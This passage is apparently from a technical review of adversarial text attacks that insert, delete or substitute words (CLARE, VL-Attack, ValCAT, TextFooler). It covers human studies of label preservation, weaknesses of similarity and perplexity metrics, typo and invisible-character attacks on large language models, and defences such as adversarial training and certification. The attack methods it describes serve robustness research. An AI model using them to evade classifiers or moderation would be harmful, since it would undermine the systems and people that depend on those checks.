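Later papers that reran CLARE report mixed results. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a competition to build attacks on text classifiers. The entry already included TextFooler, and adding CLARE improved both its success rate and its overall score in the competition. CLARE seems to have been useful alongside a substitution attack, but the result doesn't separate the effect of CLARE's insertions and merges from that of its language model.

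While testing PDBS, Liu and colleagues ran CLARE against two older types of network, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and ESIM (which compares two statements).

| Victim and dataset | Better substitution attack | CLARE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Yelp | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| LSTM, AG News | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| ESIM, MNLI | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| ESIM, QNLI | 89.6% | 91.9% |

The LSTM is so easy to fool that there is hardly room for improvement. ESIM leaves more room, yet CLARE's lead on MNLI is only 0.4 points. CLARE's advantage against these networks was mainly that it changed fewer tokens in all four tests, for example 12.4% on MNLI compared with 14.5% for TextFooler.

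The clearest disagreement is in the comparison that Ni, Sun and Liu ran for Fraud's Bargain Attack, where CLARE did worse than the best substitution attack on three of the four datasets. One of the three was AG News, where CLARE's own paper shows its largest lead. The victim model was different, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to CLARE because it sets one attack against the best of several rivals on each dataset. Still, a substitution attack with good candidates and a good search can beat one that also inserts and merges.

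## Do the edited texts keep their meaning?

An attack counts only if the text's original label is still correct after the edits. This is a weaker requirement than preserving the whole meaning, since a positive review edited to praise a different dish is still positive. Insertions and deletions pose a distinct risk to the label because they change how much a sentence claims.

Adding a descriptive word usually makes a plain statement claim more and a negated statement claim less. "A brown dog barked" implies "A dog barked", but not the reverse, while "No dog barked" implies "No brown dog barked". Deleting a descriptive word has the reverse effect in both cases, and deleting the negation turns the statement into its opposite. Replacing a word with a good synonym doesn't change what the statement claims.

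The difference matters most in inference tasks, where the label is entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral. Adding claims to either of two contradictory statements can't remove the contradiction, but it can change the label of a neutral pair. For example, the premise "A girl is singing" is neutral toward the hypothesis "A girl is singing on a stage", but inserting "on a stage" into the premise changes the correct label to entailment. The insertion attack by Shao and colleagues protects entailment pairs by adding the same phrase to both statements, but that rule doesn't cover neutral pairs.

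### Published examples

The papers on variable-length attacks print some of their successes. The last column is a judgment on whether the original label still holds.

| Attack | Edit | Original label | Victim's new label | Does the original label hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened" | neutral | contradiction | probably |
| CLARE | "taste like hot water" to "taste bland like hot water" | positive | negative | yes |
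| CLARE | "Yellow Rat Bastard" to "Yellow Rat Bastard Mall" | company | building | doubtful |
| VL-Attack | "Rome ceased to be" to "Rome not come to be" | contradiction | entailment | yes |
| VL-Attack | "never recovered" to "never recapture" | contradiction | neutral | probably not |
| ValCAT | "like molten metal" to "nothing like air" | neutral | contradiction | yes |

In the first example, from Li and colleagues, the premise is that a woman snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". The hypothesis is that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work. The pair is neutral because the premise implies that the spell failed but not how she felt about it. The attack changes the premise to "nothing *unexpected* happened", which could mean that the spell worked as planned. A reader who takes it that way would answer "contradiction", as the victim did. Neutral is still the better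 answer, because the edited premise doesn't settle whether the spell worked, but it no longer implies the failure that the hypothesis depends on.

Inserting "bland" preserves the meaning much better. The review says that the soup "doesn't just taste like hot water", and the extra word falls within that denial, so the praise is intact. CLARE also inserted "awfully" before "fast" in a remark about how quickly the order arrives, which most readers would take as "very fast". The victim model seems to have reacted to two negative-sounding words regardless of their context, which is the kind of error an attack should expose.

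The "Mall" edit is different because it adds a new claim to the text. Yellow Rat Bastard is the flagship of a chain of clothing shops, and the dataset labels it a company. A mall is a building, so the victim model's new answer is at least as good as the dataset's label.

In the Roman example from Guo and colleagues, the original premise states that Rome ceased to be a republic and became an empire, and the hypothesis denies both. The altered premise reads "Rome not come to be a republic, and became an empire", which is ungrammatical and historically wrong. Half of the premise has changed its meaning, but the contradiction label is still correct because the premise still states that Rome became an empire and the hypothesis denies it.

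The other MNLI example is weaker. The premise describes a church famous for its casket of St. Francis Xavier's relics, which contradicts the claim that the relics "were never recovered". The attack replaces "recovered" with "recapture". If nobody ever captured the relics, they could be in the church without having been recaptured, so the victim model's answer of "neutral" is defensible. This edit was a substitution, so edits that change the text's length are not the only ones that can alter its meaning.

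Shortening a text can also preserve its meaning. In a news item about Sprint's talks with Qualcomm, CLARE merged "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm", which refers to the same company.

### Tests with human readers

Papers print only a selection of their altered texts, so asking people to label many of them gives better evidence. The table shows how often people's labels matched the original ones.

| Attack and dataset | Judges per text | Unedited texts | Altered texts | Altered by a substitution attack |
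|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Attack, MNLI | 3 | – | 77% | 60% (HotFlip) |
| VL-Attack, IMDB | 3 | – | 85% | 73% (HotFlip) |
| CLARE, AG News | 5 | 71% | 68.0% | 70.1% (TextFooler) |
| ValCAT, AG News | 5 | 65% | 63% | 62% (BERT-Attack) |
| AdvExpander, Quora pairs | 3 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 71.5% (TextFooler) |
| AdvExpander, IMDB | 3 | 88.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% (TextFooler) |

To evaluate VL-Attack, Guo and colleagues sampled 100 sentences from the MNLI and IMDB test sets. Three university-educated native speakers judged the texts without knowing which attack had produced each one. For meaning, they gave a text 1 if it was similar to the original, 0.5 if ambiguous and 0 if dissimilar. VL-Attack averaged 0.86 and HotFlip 0.75. The judges also rated grammar from 1 to 5, and on MNLI VL-Attack scored 4.30, HotFlip 3.98 and the originals 4.71.

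VL-Attack's advantage over HotFlip looks larger after accounting for whether the edited texts kept their labels. On MNLI, VL-Attack fooled the victim model on about 94% of the texts it had classified correctly, and HotFlip on about 91%. Multiplying these rates by the share of texts that kept their labels gives roughly 72% and 54%. This correction is crude and based on a small sample, but it suggests that the two attacks differ more in the quality of their edits than in their raw success rates.

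It is harder to tell how many labels VL-Attack itself made wrong, because the paper gives no figure for unedited texts. People also disagree about the labels of ordinary MNLI pairs, so part of the missing 23% may not be due to the attack.

Guo and colleagues also tested this indirectly by adding altered training texts, with their original labels, to the training data. Accuracy on ordinary test texts changed by between −0.4 and +0.8 points. They reason that wrong labels would have lowered accuracy. But if there were as many altered texts as originals and 23% of the altered texts had wrong labels, only about 12% of the combined training data would be mislabelled, and models can often tolerate that much noise. The result rules out widespread damage to labels, but it can't show whether 77% or 95% of the altered texts still matched their labels.

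### When people disagree about the originals

The AG News figures need careful reading because people matched the official label on only 71% or 65% of the *unedited* articles. Li and colleagues attribute this to overlapping categories, such as business and science/technology. The item about Sprint and Qualcomm is officially labeled science/technology, but it reports two companies in negotiations, and many readers would have called it business even before any attack.

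CLARE's 68.0% therefore doesn't mean that it ruined 32% of its texts. Li and colleagues chose 300 articles on which both CLARE and TextFooler had succeeded and collected five answers for each from workers in the top-ranked 30% of a crowdsourcing service. The margin of error was about ±2.5 points, so the results don't distinguish CLARE from TextFooler, or either of them clearly from the originals. In the ValCAT study by Deng and colleagues, the two attacks differed by one article out of 100.

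The small drop from the originals also doesn't prove that the labels survived, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose people label 65 of 100 originals correctly. If an attack makes them mislabel 10 of those but correctly label 8 of the other 35, the total falls by only 2 points, to 63, even though 10 texts lost a label that readers had agreed with. To detect this, a study would have to report how many of the texts that people labelled correctly before the attack were still labelled correctly afterwards.

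The choice of texts probably makes the problem worse. Both studies used only articles that two attacks had flipped, and Deng and colleagues also required both attacks to produce the same wrong label. Articles on the border between two topics are the easiest to flip, and readers disagree about them most. BERT matches the official label on about 95% of AG News articles, far more often than these readers did, so it has presumably learned how the dataset's compilers sort borderline cases. If an attack moves such an article from one reasonable category to another, the victim model's new answer isn't necessarily wrong.

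Readers' preferences were clearer than the labels they assigned. In Li and colleagues' study, 56.1% of answers favoured CLARE's version as closer in meaning to the original, 15.8% favoured TextFooler's, and the rest were neutral. For fluency and grammar, 42.5% favoured CLARE's version and 8.9% favoured TextFooler's. Deng and colleagues' five annotators rated ValCAT's texts at 3.37 out of 5 for fluency and grammar, BERT-Attack's at 2.98 and the originals at 3.97. For similarity of meaning, they rated ValCAT's texts at 3.92 and BERT-Attack's at 3.41.

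Human judgments of whether an edited text keeps its meaning depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words, even when those words change the meaning. CLARE changed 6.1% of the tokens on AG News and TextFooler 23.3%, so CLARE's texts would look closer to the originals even if they preserved the meaning no better. Li and colleagues did ask which text better preserved the meaning, but they told judges to ignore differences in names and numbers. Judges following that instruction would ignore edits such as changing "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT" at the start of a baseball report, which keeps the topic but makes the story false.

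Morris and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable average. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from an earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

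### A larger study of nine attacks

The studies so far came mostly from the inventors of the attacks and used a handful of judges. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about nine word-based attacks. The attacks were the TextAttack library's versions, run with default settings against DistilBERT classifiers trained on IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Each participant first read five altered and five unedited reviews, one at a time in mixed order, and labelled each as positive or negative.

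| Texts | Share given the correct label |
|---|---|
| unedited | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS (synonyms from WordNet) | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| particle swarm search | 63.5% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| all nine attacks | 71.9% |

The three attacks missing from the table also swap synonyms, and people correctly labelled between 84% and 88% of the texts these attacks produced. With two labels, guessing would give 50%, so readers of CLARE's reviews did little better than chance. People gave about 210 answers for each attack, so the margin of error is about 7 points either way, far too small to explain CLARE's result.

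Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. That overstates the damage, because people also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unedited reviews. A simple model allows for this. Suppose an attack reverses the sentiment of a share $q$ of its texts and leaves the rest alone, and that readers recognise the actual sentiment with the same probability $r = 0.888$ throughout. The share of texts that get the original label is then

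$$(1-q)\,r + q\,(1-r),$$

which gives $q \approx 22\%$ for all attacks together, 43% for CLARE and 4% for TextFooler. Real edits can also leave a review muddled instead of reversing it, so these are only rough estimates.

This differs greatly from CLARE's own study, where its edits preserved labels about as often as TextFooler's. The task probably explains much of the difference. The topic of a news article depends on many words, but the sentiment of a short review may depend on one adjective. TextFooler replaces that adjective with a supposed synonym, while a masked language model may well suggest its opposite. BERT-Attack only makes substitutions and also lost significantly more labels than the unedited texts did, so CLARE's insertions and merges can't be the whole cause. The study doesn't separate their effect from the masked language model's.

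Participants also identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered and picked out 52.4% of the changed words. They knew that some of the texts had been altered, so ordinary readers would probably notice less. The instructions described the alteration as replacing words, and the questions asked people to select the modified words. This format works for substitutions but not for deletions, because readers can't select a word that is no longer there.

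### Why similarity scores miss reversals

Attacks rely on similarity scores because asking people about every candidate would be impossible. A simplified encoder shows what such a score can overlook. Suppose it gives every word its own vector, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and represents a text as their sum. For a text of $n$ different words, the cosine similarity after one edit is:

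| Edit | Similarity | 5 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| insert a word | $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$ | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| delete a word | $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| substitute an unrelated word | $(n-1)/n$ | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The score depends on how many words changed, not which ones. Deleting "not" from "The movie is not good" scores 0.89, the same as deleting "movie". CLARE's threshold is 0.7 and VL-Attack's is 0.5, so both would accept the deletion of "not", even though it reverses the review's meaning. With this encoder, an attacker could delete 14 of 20 words and still score above VL-Attack's threshold, although that attack's limit on the number of edits would stop it sooner. Insertions and deletions also score higher than substitutions, which fits the slightly higher scores for insertions in the tests of CLARE and ValCAT.

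Real encoders are trained on meaning and do better than this. Morris and colleagues report that the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark. But the benchmark contains ordinary pairs of sentences, while an attacker searches through many candidates for one that changes the victim's answer and still passes the similarity test. If a candidate that drops a negation passes, it is very likely to change a good classifier's answer, so the search favours edits that the encoder wrongly scores as similar.

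The theory by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari expresses this in mathematical form. For a small change $u$ to a text, let $u^\top A u$ be the squared distance that the victim's internal representation moves, and $u^\top B u$ the squared distance that the similarity encoder's output moves. The attacker's leverage is the largest possible ratio,

$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}.$$

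If a change to the text alters the victim's output but not the encoder's, the ratio has no upper limit, and the theory has to exclude such changes or adjust $B$. A lost negation comes close to this case when it barely changes the encoder's output. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari count any paraphrase that passes the similarity threshold and changes the prediction as clear evidence of vulnerability. That follows from their definition of sameness of meaning, but they measure disagreement between two models, and the victim may be the correct one.

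### What perplexity and edit counts reward

Perplexity has a different weakness, in that it never looks at the original text. A fluent sentence that says the opposite can score as well as a faithful one. Because perplexity averages over tokens, predictable additions can even improve it. Take a text of 10 tokens with a perplexity of 60 and insert 2 tokens that the language model expected with a probability of one half each. If the other probabilities stay the same, the new perplexity is

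$$\exp\!\left(\frac{10 \ln 60 + 2 \ln 2}{12}\right) \approx 34,$$

although none of the original words has become any more natural.

ValCAT's text is more fluent than BERT-Attack's by both perplexity and human ratings. On AG News, perplexity was 136 for ValCAT, 327 for BERT-Attack and 98 for the originals. ValCAT therefore closed more than 80% of the gap between BERT-Attack and unedited text when measured by perplexity, but only about 40% when measured by annotators' ratings. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but perplexity seems to overstate the fluency of text that another language model wrote.

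Counting edits doesn't protect the meaning either. Under Li and colleagues' rule for merges, changing "not bad" to "good" counts as two modified words even though it preserves the meaning, while changing it to "bad" counts as only one even though it reverses the meaning. Edit distance and Deng and colleagues' formula for spans give the same counts. Deleting one "not" from a 200-word review gives a perturbation rate of 0.5%, which any of these papers would report as an excellent result.

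The rules give different counts for other edits, so comparisons between papers are unreliable. Changing "yesterday posted" to "posted yesterday" counts as one modified word under Deng and colleagues' formula but has an edit distance of two. Inserting "flightless" would count as two changes under Guo and colleagues' method, which counts word pieces, and as one in a paper that counts words.

### Stricter constraints

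Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but required higher similarity, both between the swapped words and between the whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. They used people's judgments to set the similarity thresholds. People found the new texts closer in meaning to the originals and harder to spot as altered, but the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

So most of TextFooler's apparent success depended on edits that fail a standard set to match human judgment. The lower figure isn't the true rate of valid attacks, because a strict threshold on an imperfect score also rejects good edits and can still accept some that reverse the meaning. The experiment also covered only substitutions. Judging by the simplified encoder, attacks that insert and delete may need an even higher threshold, since the same damage to the meaning lowers their similarity score less.

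### When readers notice but the attack still works

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that texts that readers misunderstand or find suspicious are no real threat. Their example is fake news, which has to get past a detector and then convince people. An altered story about "Donald Hobo" and "Slut Tower" may fool the detector, but it won't persuade many readers.

Some attackers don't need to fool their readers. An insult with an odd word inserted is still an insult, and customers for an illegal file don't mind signs of editing. What looks suspicious also depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework may stand out in an academic paper. In many systems, a classifier also acts before anyone reads the text. Character edits are often easy to notice, but people classified HotFlip's altered news articles almost as accurately as the originals.

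This reply applies to clumsy texts whose label is still clear, such as the one about Rome, but not to texts whose label has changed. If an edit removes the insult from a message, for example, a moderation system is correct to let it through.

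## Do such edits still mislead large language models?

On average, replacing two or three words in the description of a programming task is enough to make an older language model write a program that behaves differently. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, looked for the smallest such change on 900 Java tasks. They tested Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 13B and Falcon 7B, all of which are now several generations old. Their search works as follows:

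1. It replaces up to five words in the description, each with one of its five nearest neighbours in an embedding space. This gives 236 paraphrases per task on average.
2. It sorts the paraphrases by their distance from the original, which takes no queries.
3. It submits them in that order and stops when the model writes a program that behaves differently on automatically generated tests.

The search averaged between 13 and 17 queries per task, so very roughly one close paraphrase in fifteen breaks the program. The search needs only the model's output text.

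Because text is discrete, Paul and colleagues measure two distances for each task $t$. The first is the distance to the nearest failure,

$$\Delta(t) = \min\{\, d(x, t) : \text{the model fails on } x \,\}.$$

The second is the safe distance, the largest distance at which the model still succeeds on some paraphrase and on every closer one. The two distances are equal for images but can differ for text, because there may be no paraphrase between them. For Gemini Pro, the first averaged 0.53 and the second 0.50, measured between sentence embeddings.

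The figure of two or three words summarises results across ten distance measures. When Paul and colleagues sorted the paraphrases by word edit distance, the first one to mislead the model had 1.1 to 1.4 changed words on average, so a single substitution was often enough.

However, many of the paraphrases don't keep the meaning. In a task about replacing one character in a text with another, the nearest neighbours of "character" include "protagonist", and those of "write" include "notes". Paul and colleagues deliberately kept such errors because people also choose wrong words, but few programmers would write "protagonist" in this task, so the results probably overstate how fragile the models are. The search also only substitutes words, so it can't measure the added effect of insertions and deletions.

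Other work on code finds smaller average effects. *CREME* (2025) cites tests in which 18 kinds of change to task descriptions lowered performance by 4.8% to 6.1% on average and by 21.2% at worst. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) concludes that word edits do more harm than character edits, but the differences are small. The median robustness score of CodeLlama 7B was 0.110 under word edits and 0.113 under character edits.

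The largest drop occurred because the models copied the edits into their code. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied random word-level edits, such as typos and stray spaces, to HumanEval, a set of Python problems. The share of problems solved fell from 37.2% to 0.9% for Qwen3 32B and from 47.6% to 1.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models wrote "numbe r" for the variable "number", for example, and a program with that error can't run even if its logic is right.

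### What changes for the attacker

A fine-tuned classifier returns a probability for each label, but a commercial language model often returns only text. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) therefore treats GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as hard-label targets, meaning that the attacker sees the predicted label but no probabilities. The score-based attacks that insert and delete words need those probabilities, so they can't be used here.

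Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, ask the model how confident it is in its answer and use the reply in place of the missing probability. On three datasets, this worked better than earlier hard-label attacks against classifiers built on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The attack substitutes words, but the stated confidence could also guide insertions and deletions.

An attacker can also have a language model write the altered text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes such an attack on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, in which another language model checks that the meaning is similar. Many attempts succeeded without repeated refinement, which could save queries. However, the results depend on the checking model's judgment of similarity.

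Queries are also slower. In Paul and colleagues' experiments, each query took about 18 seconds because the model had to write a program. At that speed, the 166 queries that TextFooler averaged on film-review sentences would take 50 minutes, and CLARE's upper limit of about 27,000 queries for a 46-word news item would take more than five days. A model can return a one-word label much faster, and an attacker can send queries in parallel. But a commercial provider usually charges for each query.

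The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and acknowledge that they can't fully separate this variation from the effect of their edits. An attacker who sees a label change also can't be sure the edit caused it, and may need to repeat the query.

All these attacks have to preserve the meaning of an existing text, unlike methods that optimise a free-standing string to steer a chat model.

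### One character, different tokens

An inserted character can change the model's input more than it changes the visible text. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives this example:

| Text | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| a young swan | a / young / swan | 3 |
| a youneg swan | a / you / neg / swan | 4 |
| a young swan, split differently | a / y / oung / swan | 4 |

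Inserting one "e" is a single character edit, but the second row differs from the first by two token edits: "you" replaces "young", and "neg" is new. The model no longer receives the token for "young" and has to recover the word from a pronoun and a fragment that probably appeared in its training data mostly in words such as "negative".

The third row has as many tokens as the misspelled second row but no misspelling. If the model gets the third row right but the second wrong, the unfamiliar number of tokens can't be the whole explanation for the error.

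In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran an extreme version of this test on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They left the text unchanged but gave the model every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3 32B and from 82.8% to 69.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Large models can therefore read correctly spelled words fairly well one character at a time, while smaller ones struggle.

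Next they inserted invisible characters, which a reader doesn't see but a model receives when someone copies the text. With one after every character, "the" becomes six tokens. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K:

| Invisible characters after each character | Qwen3 30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| one | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| three | 2.2% | 70.6% |

This is a pure insertion attack, and the text looks unchanged to a human reader. But the edit budget is very large, since one insertion per character doubles the length of the text. A simple filter could also delete the invisible characters.

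Visible insertions can do even more damage. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" after every character, Qwen3 30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. They found that the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, often merged a single "A" with its neighbours. When they forced it to keep every character separate, one "A" no longer did more damage than two. So how a tokeniser groups characters can matter a great deal, even though splitting clean text into single characters does large models little harm.

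*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares character edits and word edits at the same rate of 10%. With the tokenisers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama, character edits changed the token sequence six to seven times as much as word edits. Part of this gap probably arises because the same rate damages more words when it is applied to characters. If every character has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error, compared with 10% of words under word edits. Per damaged word, character edits would then change the token sequence roughly 1.6 times as much.

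*TokSuite* (2025) finds that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on textual entailment when no word in the input is split. This is weaker evidence, because tokenisers mostly split rare words, and texts with rare words may be harder anyway.

### Which edits do the damage?

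Few recent studies report insertions, deletions and substitutions separately. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares six kinds of change, none of them an insertion or deletion. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) also excludes both from its typo tests, although it allows doubled letters. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) does test all three kinds of character edit separately on trivia questions, along with word insertions and deletions. But it uses these tests mainly to find out whether storing a model's parameters less precisely makes the model less robust, and it finds that moderate compression doesn't.

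Brittlebench separates some of the edits. Romanou and colleagues averaged accuracy over six sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78.6% | 74.0% | 66.4% |
| typos in about half the words | 74.4% | 64.7% | 58.9% |
| common words such as "the" deleted | 74.1% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| runs of up to ten spaces inserted | 72.2% | 69.5% | 60.9% |
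| words split by an inserted space | 76.7% | 70.4% | 64.0% |
| words merged by deleting a space | 76.7% | 70.2% | 65.9% |
| five quotation marks added at each end | 76.8% | 73.2% | 59.8% |

Surprisingly, deleting common words, which carry little information, did about as much harm as misspelling half the text. Adding quotation marks hardly affected GPT-5 but lowered Llama 3.3's score by more than six points.

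Part of the loss in the GPT-5 column seems to come from almost any change to the prompt. GPT-5 lost 3.5 to 3.8 points from splitting words, merging them or adding spaces around punctuation, and slightly more from fluent paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues also ran it with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, though, reducing its average loss on the most harmful edits from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

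These edits seem to have preserved the correct answers. A GPT-5 judge checked 2,400 altered questions and found only five that had lost essential information. Three people labelled a smaller sample, and the judge agreed with them 94% of the time.

Even a few typos can lower a model's accuracy substantially. According to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), misspelling 5% of the words by one character each lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini.

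The clearest contrast between inserting words and damaging them comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They either changed one character in 10% of the words or inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know" at the same rate. The table averages accuracy over four benchmarks of reading comprehension, common sense and arithmetic:

| Model | No edit | Character substituted | Neighbouring characters swapped | Fillers inserted |
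|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4, thinking mode | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 69.8% |

Fillers made almost no difference to the open models, so an attacker who inserts words can't rely on extra length to cause errors and has to choose words that affect the answer. Character substitutions hurt GPT-5.4 more in thinking mode than without it, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model.

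Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to broken tokens, not to the longer input. They tested this on 500 arithmetic problems, using texts with almost equal numbers of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B solved 64.2% with substituted characters and 66.2% with neutral padding, a gap that could easily be chance. It solved 68.2% with swapped characters, more than with the padding. A regression on 4,160 examples supports their explanation better than this test does. But substitutions at the same rate lowered this model's arithmetic accuracy by 18 points in the main experiment and by 5 in the controlled test, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

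Some of the arithmetic errors may also be correct answers to a changed question. Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers account for most of the arithmetic failures. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which makes the original answer wrong. This would also fit the finding that swaps did more harm than substitutions on arithmetic for all four open models. Brittlebench avoids the problem by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

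### Random edits and chosen ones

Most of these measurements use random edits, whereas an attacker can try many and keep one that works. Suppose a random edit has a 5% chance of turning a correct answer into a wrong one. If every attempt were independent, trying 20 versions would succeed on

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

of the questions. In practice, the same questions tend to fail repeatedly while others hardly ever do, so the figure should lie somewhere between 5% and 64%. A search that learns from each reply could do better.

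Charmer did very well against a Llama 2 chat model, but the model was small and the attack used its output scores. None of these newer studies compares a fixed-length attack with a variable-length one on the same large language model, so the gains measured on BERT may not carry over.

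## Can a model be made robust to edits that change length?

The usual defence is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model on its own training texts, gives the altered texts their original labels, and trains the model on both the altered and original texts. When Li and colleagues did this with CLARE, their attack that substitutes, inserts and merges words, its success rate against BERT fell from 79.1% to 61.1%. Deng and colleagues report that the success rate of ValCAT, which rewrites and inserts whole spans, fell from 93.1% to 72.4%.

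Both attacks still succeed on most texts after this training. A 20-token text has about 1.2 million neighbours one edit away, and the training data can include only a few of them. An attacker who runs the search again on the retrained model often finds others that fool it.

These figures are also a best case for the defence, because the attacks used for testing also supplied the training examples. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training but less well against new ones.

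### A translator that has to guess the length first

Adversarial training with length changes should help most when the model itself depends on length. Guo and colleagues tested this on a translation model that uses mask-predict decoding. An ordinary translation model writes one token at a time and stops when it produces an end marker, so it never has to commit to a length. Mask-predict is faster because it fills in many tokens at once, but it has to know how many blanks to fill:

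1. The model reads the source sentence and predicts how many tokens the translation will have.
2. It lays out that many blanks and fills them all in parallel.
3. It blanks out the tokens it is least sure of and fills them again, using the others as context. It repeats this for a few rounds.

If the model lays out five blanks for a translation that needs six tokens, it has to leave something out, however well it encodes the source sentence. A second weakness is that the tokens around the blanks come from a correct translation during training, but in use they are the model's own predictions and may be wrong.

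To address both problems, Guo and colleagues used VL-Attack to edit the source sentence and the visible part of the translation, but left the tokens the model had to predict unchanged. Translation has no clear equivalent of a flipped label, so they made a random number of edits, from one to 15% of the sentence length. They then fine-tuned the model on the original and altered sentences together. The table shows BLEU scores on ordinary test sentences, where higher is better.

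| Model | German to English | English to German | English to Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| mask-predict | 31.71 | 27.03 | 33.08 |
| trained on HotFlip's examples | 32.05 | 26.91 | 33.12 |
| trained on VL-Attack's examples | 33.18 | 27.55 | 33.57 |
| ordinary left-to-right model | 32.59 | 28.04 | 34.13 |

HotFlip's examples, which only substitute words, made almost no difference. A substitution keeps the source sentence the same length, so the model learns nothing new about how the lengths of the source and the translation relate. After an insertion or deletion, the model has to produce the same translation from a source sentence of a different length, which should make its length prediction more robust. VL-Attack's examples raised the score by 1.47 points on German to English, putting it above the ordinary model's, and by about half a point on the other two pairs.

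Length is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because HotFlip and VL-Attack differ in other ways too. A version of VL-Attack restricted to substitutions would have been a better comparison. Training the ordinary left-to-right model on the same examples would also have helped, since that model doesn't predict a length and should gain less.

The retrained model also held up much better under attack. Guo and colleagues ran both attacks afresh on each German-to-English model, with three edits per sentence:

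| Model | No attack | HotFlip | VL-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| mask-predict | 31.71 | 21.01 | 19.47 |
| trained on VL-Attack's examples | 33.18 | 29.85 | 27.13 |

VL-Attack lowered the original model's score by 39%, but the retrained model's by only 18%. The drop caused by HotFlip shrank even more, from 34% to 10%, although the training examples didn't come from HotFlip. However, HotFlip chooses substitutions with the same gradient formula as VL-Attack, so it was not really a new kind of attack for the retrained model. Guo and colleagues didn't test the retrained model against any gradient-free attack, and for their retrained classifiers they report only the accuracy on ordinary texts.

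The BLEU scores under attack are also hard to interpret, because they still compare the output with the translation of the *original* sentence. If an edit changes the meaning, a good translator should change its output, which would lower its score. Some of the measured robustness could therefore come from ignoring edits that change the meaning.

### Why proofs for substitution don't cover insertions

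A defence tested only against known attacks may fail against a new one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that other researchers had defeated six of the nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference months before the conference took place. Such failures led to work on certificates, which are proofs that no edit within a stated distance can change a particular prediction, whatever attack produces it.

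The first certificates for text covered synonym substitutions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) uses interval bound propagation. Each word has a list of allowed substitutes, and the method finds the lowest and highest values that each coordinate of the word's embedding can take across that list. It then passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range for each label's score. If the predicted label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no combination of allowed substitutions can change the prediction.

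A simple classifier might give each word a score and label a review positive if the total is above zero. In "The movie is really fantastic", suppose "fantastic" and its synonyms score between 1.2 and 2.0, "really" and its synonyms score between 0.3 and 0.5, and the other words always score 0. The total can't fall below 1.5, so we know that no combination of synonyms can change the label, without testing each one.

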